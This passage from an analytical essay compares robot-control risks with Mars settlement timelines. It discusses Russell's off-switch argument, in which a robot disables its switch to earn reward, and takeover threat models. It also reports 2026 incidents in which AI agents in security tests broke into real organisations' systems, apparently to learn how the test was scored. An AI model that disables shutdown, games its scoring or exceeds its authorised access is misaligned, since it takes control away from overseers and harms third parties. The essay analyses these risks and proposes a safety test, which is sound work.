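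| Mid-2028, on the planned timeline | ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public |
| 2 August 2028, at the latest | EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | AI that performs a safety function in a machine |
| No firm date | Revised ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry and medicine |
| No firm date | ISO 25785-2 | Applications of balancing robots in industry |
| No firm date | ISO 25874 | Requirements common to service and industrial robots |
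| No firm date | ISO 4448 series | Behaviour of robots on pavements and at kerbs |

ISO lists the common requirements in ISO 25874 as a working draft, an earlier stage than the committee draft of ISO 25785-1.

None of the entries is a dedicated standard for walking robots in shops, stations or homes. If ISO began work on such a standard when ISO 25785-1 is due and again allowed three years, the new standard would be ready in mid-2031. Work could start sooner, and companies can sell robots in many places without one. But a care home whose insurer requires such a standard would probably have to wait until the 2030s for a walking robot, even if the technology were ready earlier.

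## Robot control risks and space settlement compared in time

Most robot safety standards deal with machines that fall on someone or don't stop in time. Many people fear the larger risk that robots will stop obeying us. In 2015 and 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared that fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and people still quote him. A decade later we can roughly check the comparison, because a few people have forecast both robots and space travel.

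### Three ways to lose control

A single robot can hurt someone by mistake, as the security robot in Palo Alto did when it ran over a toddler's foot. A robot only has to be heavy or strong for this to happen. Social skills would make such accidents rarer, since a robot that expects a toddler to lurch sideways can leave more room.

A fleet can also go wrong all at once, because of a shared fault or because an intruder gets into the system that directs it. A busy holiday was enough on 4 July 2026, when, according to Brooks, Waymo's cars caused traffic jams lasting hours across the north side of San Francisco as crowds headed for the fireworks by the Golden Gate Bridge.

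Faults shared by many robots concentrate harm in time. If 10,000 robots each have a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring someone on any given day, they injure one person a day on average, and hospitals can cope. If the same robots are safe except on one day in 10,000, when a bad software update makes every one of them injure somebody, the long-run average is the same, but 10,000 people need an ambulance on the same afternoon.

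An intruder doesn't need a socially capable robot and might prefer one that isn't. Anyone who took over the connection that 1X's employees use to steer the NEO humanoid could control a robot in a stranger's home without needing any AI. Requiring the owner to approve each session is good protection if the robot itself enforces it, but much weaker if only the company's servers do. Autonomy can reduce this risk. Some customers of Robust.AI, Brooks's company, insist on keeping its warehouse robots off all outside networks, which would be impossible if the robots relied on remote operators.

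In the twelfth Delphi round, Japanese experts rated the importance of technology that keeps intruders out of infrastructure, cars and personal connected devices at 1.85 out of 2. Koiwai reports that the topic scored 1.39 in a 2021 follow-up to the previous round, and that it was the only one of the new top five that was also in the top ten then. The topic doesn't mention robots, but a home robot is a connected device that can also physically act on its surroundings.

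The third possibility is that an AI system uses machines for purposes that the people responsible for it oppose. This is what most people mean by robots taking over. The system would have to plan, keep to its plan when people object, and have access to machines such as cars, drones or factory equipment. It might get further by paying or deceiving people. In Rees, Richardson and Wolpert's *Will robots take over the world?* (2013), the astronomer Martin Rees worried about a version without robot bodies, in which computer networks come to act like a single "brain" with goals contrary to human welfare.

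Capable robots would make an AI takeover harder to reverse. Today an AI system depends on people to run power stations, replace failed parts and carry things, and people can refuse. Millions of dexterous robots would weaken that check. Dexterity would matter more for this than social skill, although robots that people accept would be in far more buildings.

### Ng's argument at full strength

In *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, Higginbotham (2016) quotes Andrew Ng at a conference that March: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Ng accepted that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about. He didn't object to others forming committees on the subject, but he didn't want to join one.

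He had explained himself better in a 2015 interview that became Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He pictured a colonised Mars, hundreds of years in the future, where pollution was killing people, and imagined being asked how he could not care about them. He replied that it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

Ng's comparison is about what work is useful now, and the danger could still be real. A committee on air safety in 1850 might not have invented the flight recorder even if it had met every week, because nobody knew what an aeroplane would be like. Its members would also have had less time to deal with the steam boilers that were exploding around them. For Ng, the more immediate problem was unemployment. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested paying people to study.

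He also considered the safety of nearer machines. In the 2016 talk he discussed how a self-driving car should respond to a construction worker who holds up a hand, and proposed giving the worker a Wi-Fi beacon or something else a car can read. People therefore misuse his comparison when they cite it as a reason not to worry about a robot running over someone's foot.

His evidence that dangerous AI was remote is now out of date. Splinter reports that he pointed to translation programs, which had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime and were still far worse than human translators. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He may have been right about that, but new methods arrived within a few years, and language models now translate and converse well. He also treated the question partly as one about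 sentience, though a machine can ignore an order without being sentient.

### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that when to start preparing depends on how long preparation will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing, because we couldn't know in advance how long we would need.

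The asteroid example is a good argument that distant dangers can't always wait, but Ng could accept it and still object. Engineers could start useful work on an asteroid right away because we know what it is and how it moves. Ng's complaint was that he wouldn't know what to do now about evil AI.

Russell's other, better objection is that the Mars comparison sounds absurd partly because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable. He thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what we would breathe, drink or eat there. Overpopulation would then be an immediate problem, because Mars would be overpopulated as soon as the first ship landed if it carried five people and only enough air for four.

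Russell rejects the idea that we could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He argues that a superintelligent system would anticipate this and prevent it, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. The system doesn't need to fear death to behave this way. For example, if a robot earns one point for finishing the washing-up and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first, it can expect 0.8 points if it leaves the switch alone and 1 point if it disables the switch.

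The example assumes a robot that plans ahead, has information about the switch and acts only to earn points. Many of today's home robots mainly copy recordings of people doing chores, and a system that copies has no score to protect. The argument applies better to robots that learn by trial and error, with a reward for finishing, and to general AI models that plan a task from beginning to end. Russell's deeper worry is that nobody can list everything that should lose points, even though a designer could deduct points for touching the switch.

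Rodney Brooks raises a different objection to this picture. In the passage that Russell quotes, Brooks says a program could not be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of our goals without understanding the problems it was causing us. Russell answers that the program may understand those problems perfectly well, but they won't affect what it does if they aren't part of its objective. For example, a robot told to tidy the flat by six might know how much a half-finished jigsaw means to its owner and still put it back in the box.

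Here I think each of them is right about a different kind of machine.

Brooks's view fits language models, which have learned a great deal about what people object to and whose answers reflect this, while Russell's fits systems trained heavily to raise a score. Companies now build systems that combine features of both.

### When preparation has to start

Russell's point about timing can be used to calculate when preparation needs to start. The latest start date is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches the highest level you would accept while unprepared, minus the number of years preparation takes. If there is a 10% chance of arrival by 2032 and preparation takes ten years, guarding against that chance meant starting in 2022, even if the median arrival date is 2050.

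The table extends the example. All of its probabilities are invented.

| Chance of arrival | By | Latest start, 3 years of preparation | Latest start, 10 years | Latest start, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2029 | 2022 | 2012 |
| 25% | 2038 | 2035 | 2028 | 2018 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2047 | 2040 | 2030 |

Someone who plans around the median date and starts preparing in 2040 will be ready in 2050, but there is a 50% chance that the robots will arrive before then.

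The same calculation can include Ng's argument if we assume that preparation takes ten years of fully useful work, but that until 2030 a year of work achieves only a fifth as much because nobody knows what the machines will look like. A team that starts in 2022 has done the equivalent of 1.6 years by 2030 and finishes in 2038. A team that waits until 2030 finishes in 2040. The first team works eight years longer to finish less than two years earlier, and both teams finish well after 2032. If early work is half as useful as later work, the first team finishes in 2036, four years before the second.

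The disagreement is mostly about how useful early work is, which differs among the three risks. Engineers know what to do about a robot that might fall on someone, and a standard takes about three years. Sergey Levine's median date for a robot housekeeper is 2030. If he is right, work on a standard for walking robots in homes has to be under way by 2027 to have even odds of being ready in time, and the committee's standard for workplaces isn't due until 2028.

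Engineers also know how to protect a fleet. They can limit what a remote command may do, send updates to a few robots first, and give each robot a way to stop that doesn't depend on the network. This work is useful now, regardless of when human-level AI arrives.

Nobody knows how long it would take to prepare for an AI system that resists its owners, or everything that preparation would involve. Ng's argument is strongest in this case. But not knowing how long preparation would take is also a reason to begin early, and a small team can at least find out how much work is needed.

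### What Ng said later

Ng said in 2015 that he didn't know how to work productively on a remote problem, but he later proposed a way to do so. *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, from late 2023, doesn't mention Mars but recommends that Congress fund agencies such as the standards institute NIST and the Department of Energy to write out the steps of each supposed catastrophe and estimate its odds.

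He gave his own rough estimate of the chance that an AI takeover causes human extinction in the next 100 years. It has three steps, none of which requires a robot. He put the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity at under 0.1%. He gave under 1% for the other leading systems failing to notice and stop it, and under 1% for the rogue system gaining the means, perhaps by manipulating people who control nuclear weapons. Multiplying these upper limits gives 1 in 10 million.

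With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance works out to an average of 800 deaths over the century. Road accidents kill more people than that in a day. Ng is therefore right about priorities if the estimate is correct.

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, and the result is very sensitive to them. The second figure should be the chance that other systems fail given that one has already gone rogue. Companies train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one may well exist in the rest. If that chance is 50% instead of 1%, the total rises to 1 in 200,000. The reasoning could also be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that Ng has missed something and the true risk is 1%, the overall risk is at least 0.1%, or 10,000 times his figure.

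The estimate also covers only extinction. If a system misdirected every delivery robot in Los Angeles for a week, that would be a serious loss of control, but it would barely affect the estimate.

Ng argued that AI that finds security flaws helps defenders more than intruders, because defenders can then fix the flaws. He made an exception for unequal contests, such as a hostile state against a regional bank. A family with a robot is even less well defended than a bank. It can't fix the software itself, so it depends on a manufacturer that may close, as the maker of the children's robot Moxie did.

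Ng wants governments to regulate uses of AI but not the underlying technology, much as they regulate cars and blenders but not electric motors. Lifting people out of bed with a humanoid robot is one such use, so someone could share Ng's doubts about the risk of extinction from AI and still want strict rules for care robots.

Ng has remained sceptical. The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026) summarises an August interview in which he said that a handful of large AI companies exaggerate the risks to get regulation that suits them. They may have that motive, but it isn't evidence of how big the risks are, and companies that sell robots have a motive to understate them.

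### Landings, outposts and settlements

Forecasts about space, like forecasts about robots, are easy to confuse because they can refer to different milestones. A landing can last a few days, an outpost has rotating crews and supplies from Earth, and a self-sustaining settlement would survive if the ships stopped coming. Ng's overpopulated Mars would require a self-sustaining settlement followed by a long period of growth.

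Even the dates for landings have slipped. According to SJAC (2021), the Japanese aerospace industry's association, the United States announced plans in 2019 for a crewed Moon landing in 2024, an outpost in orbit around the Moon, and a crewed landing on Mars in the 2030s. An international group of space agencies revised its own plan to match in August 2020, so the agreement among the agencies' dates is weak evidence that the dates are realistic.

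As of mid-2026, NASA's next step was a crewed test in Earth orbit in 2027, when it wants to try docking with landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. Brooks writes that NASA reopened SpaceX's lander contract to competition because the lander was running so late. Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon, but in May one of its rockets exploded on the launch pad during a test and destroyed most of the launch complex. If a landing follows in 2028, the date will have slipped four years in the seven years since the announcement, or about seven months per year. Musk's date for delivering Optimus to other companies has slipped faster, by about ten months per year.

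Brooks predicted in 2018 that people on Mars would use previously landed cargo no earlier than 2032 and establish the first "permanent" colony no earlier than 2036. These dates looked wildly pessimistic at the time compared with the forecasts of SpaceX's chief executive. Brooks now thinks he "got sucked into the hype" and calls both dates wildly optimistic.

The launch schedule for Mars supports his view. Good opportunities to leave come about every 26 months. If cargo leaves around the start of 2029, a crew could follow in early 2031 and be using the cargo by the end of that year. If the cargo isn't ready in time, it leaves in 2031 and the crew can't follow until 2033.

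The word "permanent" could also mean an outpost with rotating crews. People have staffed bases in Antarctica year-round for decades, but the crews could not stay long without supplies. In 2013 Rees suggested giving other planets a protected status like Antarctica's, at least until we know they have no native life. He preferred robotic craft and asteroid mining to remaking planets for people, and he gave no date for human settlement.

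If 1,000 people lived on Mars in 2040 and the population grew by 2% a year, it would take about 350 years to reach a million. If immigration raised growth to 10% a year, it would still take until about 2112. Many cities have more than a million people, so Ng's "hundreds of years" was a reasonable guess for how long it would take Mars to become overpopulated.

Japan's Delphi survey is of little use for dates that far off. In 2019 NISTEP grouped space with the oceans, the Earth and basic science, and asked about the years to 2050. The last dated answer was "2051 or later", so a respondent who expected a settlement in 2070 would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2700. NISTEP's 2010 review of old forecasts suggests why such topics run late. Experts often blamed both cost and technical problems for delays in space and ocean topics, but mostly blamed technical problems for those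 in medicine.

Robots are expensive too, but a company can sell them one at a time and learn from failures much faster. In ten years, a Mars programme gets four or five launch opportunities, while a robot company that updates its software every month gets 120 attempts, each on all the robots it has sold.

### Robots and space on the same lists

| Forecaster | Robots | Space |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018 | Gets around almost any US home, as an expensive product: NET 2030 | People on Mars use cargo landed earlier: NET 2032 |
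| Brooks, 2018 | Seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog: NET 2048 | First "permanent" colony on Mars: NET 2036 |
| Rees, 2013 | May relate to people as adeptly as we do: later this century | Tiny robotic craft have mapped the whole solar system: by 2100 |
| Rees, 2013 | Superhuman intellect: within a few centuries | Human settlement: no date |

Brooks's list gives an earlier date for a Mars colony than for a robot with the social sense of a dog, but these are "no earlier than" dates, so the colony need not come first. Brooks also now describes the list as a whole as a little too optimistic and its Mars dates as wildly too optimistic.

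Progress since 2018 suggests the same conclusion. By late 2026, robots could do some chores in unfamiliar homes, but no one had landed any supplies on Mars for a future crew.

Rees expected robots to get on with people long before they could outthink them. The order has been less clear so far, with AI models solving difficult problems in text while robots still drop objects. Daniel Wolpert, an engineer who answered the same questions as Rees in 2013, said that no robot had the dexterity of a five-year-old and no machine recognised speech as reliably as a person. His claim about dexterity has held up much better than his claim about speech. Wolpert also thought it highly ambitious to expect anything close to human creative intelligence by 2063.

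Rees wanted robots to remain "idiot savants", brilliant at calculation but unable to outwit us. That goal is hard to reconcile with social capability. A robot that moves politely through a crowd has to predict what people will do next, and a robot that comforts a frightened patient has to judge what will change her mind. Those skills are also useful for manipulating people. Designers can limit the danger by giving a robot only the social skills its job requires, so a delivery robot would learn to predict where pedestrians will walk but not how to persuade them.

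The comparison to overpopulation on Mars doesn't fit accidents and fleet failures, which have already happened on city streets. It better fits a takeover that relies on millions of dexterous robots, since nobody can build such robots yet. Even so, the forecasts for capable robots run from 2030 to some time after 2050, whereas an overpopulated Mars is probably at least a century away.

### When software agents exceeded their authority

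In 2026, AI systems without bodies got out of their operators' control. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. In the best-known case, in July, hundreds of agents took part, and the victim reported the attack before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

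This is close to what Russell described. The agents had an objective, and the limits of the test stood in the way. Nothing suggests that they hated anyone or feared being switched off. The case also weakens the second step of Ng's estimate, which relies on other AI systems to raise the alarm. Agents built on the same model aren't independent checks on one another, and here many of them joined in. But the case isn't evidence for his first step, because no agent chose a goal that involved wiping out humanity.

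OpenAI contained the agents once it knew what they were doing, so the incident shows slow detection more than an inability to stop them. Robots may be easier to detect. A computer break-in can go unseen for days, while people will notice a humanoid in the wrong garden within minutes. According to Brooks, the humanoids of early 2026 drained their batteries within minutes, so a disobedient one would soon have stopped by itself. Owners will want robots that recharge without help, which will remove this crude but effective safeguard.

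Slow production also limits the risk from robots for now. A company can start a thousand software agents in minutes, but Tesla builds only several hundred Optimus robots a week, so it needs weeks to build a thousand. This limit no longer protects people once the robots are in their homes, because a single update can reach all of them overnight.

A robot's mistakes can be harder to undo than a program's, and stopping it can be dangerous. An engineer can cut off a malfunctioning program in the middle of a task, but cutting the power to 10,000 heavy humanoids while they are walking would make them fall wherever they were, including on stairs. Any company with a large fleet will need a stop command that makes each robot put down what it is holding and sit on the floor, and will need to secure that command against intruders.

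The 2026 cases don't show whether an agent that exceeds its authority on a computer would do the same with a robot. The question is now practical because general AI models such as GPT-6 Astra can already direct simulated robots through household chores. Researchers could test it in the same simulators without risking physical harm. They would order the model to stop halfway through a task, offer full marks only for finishing, and count how often it carried on.
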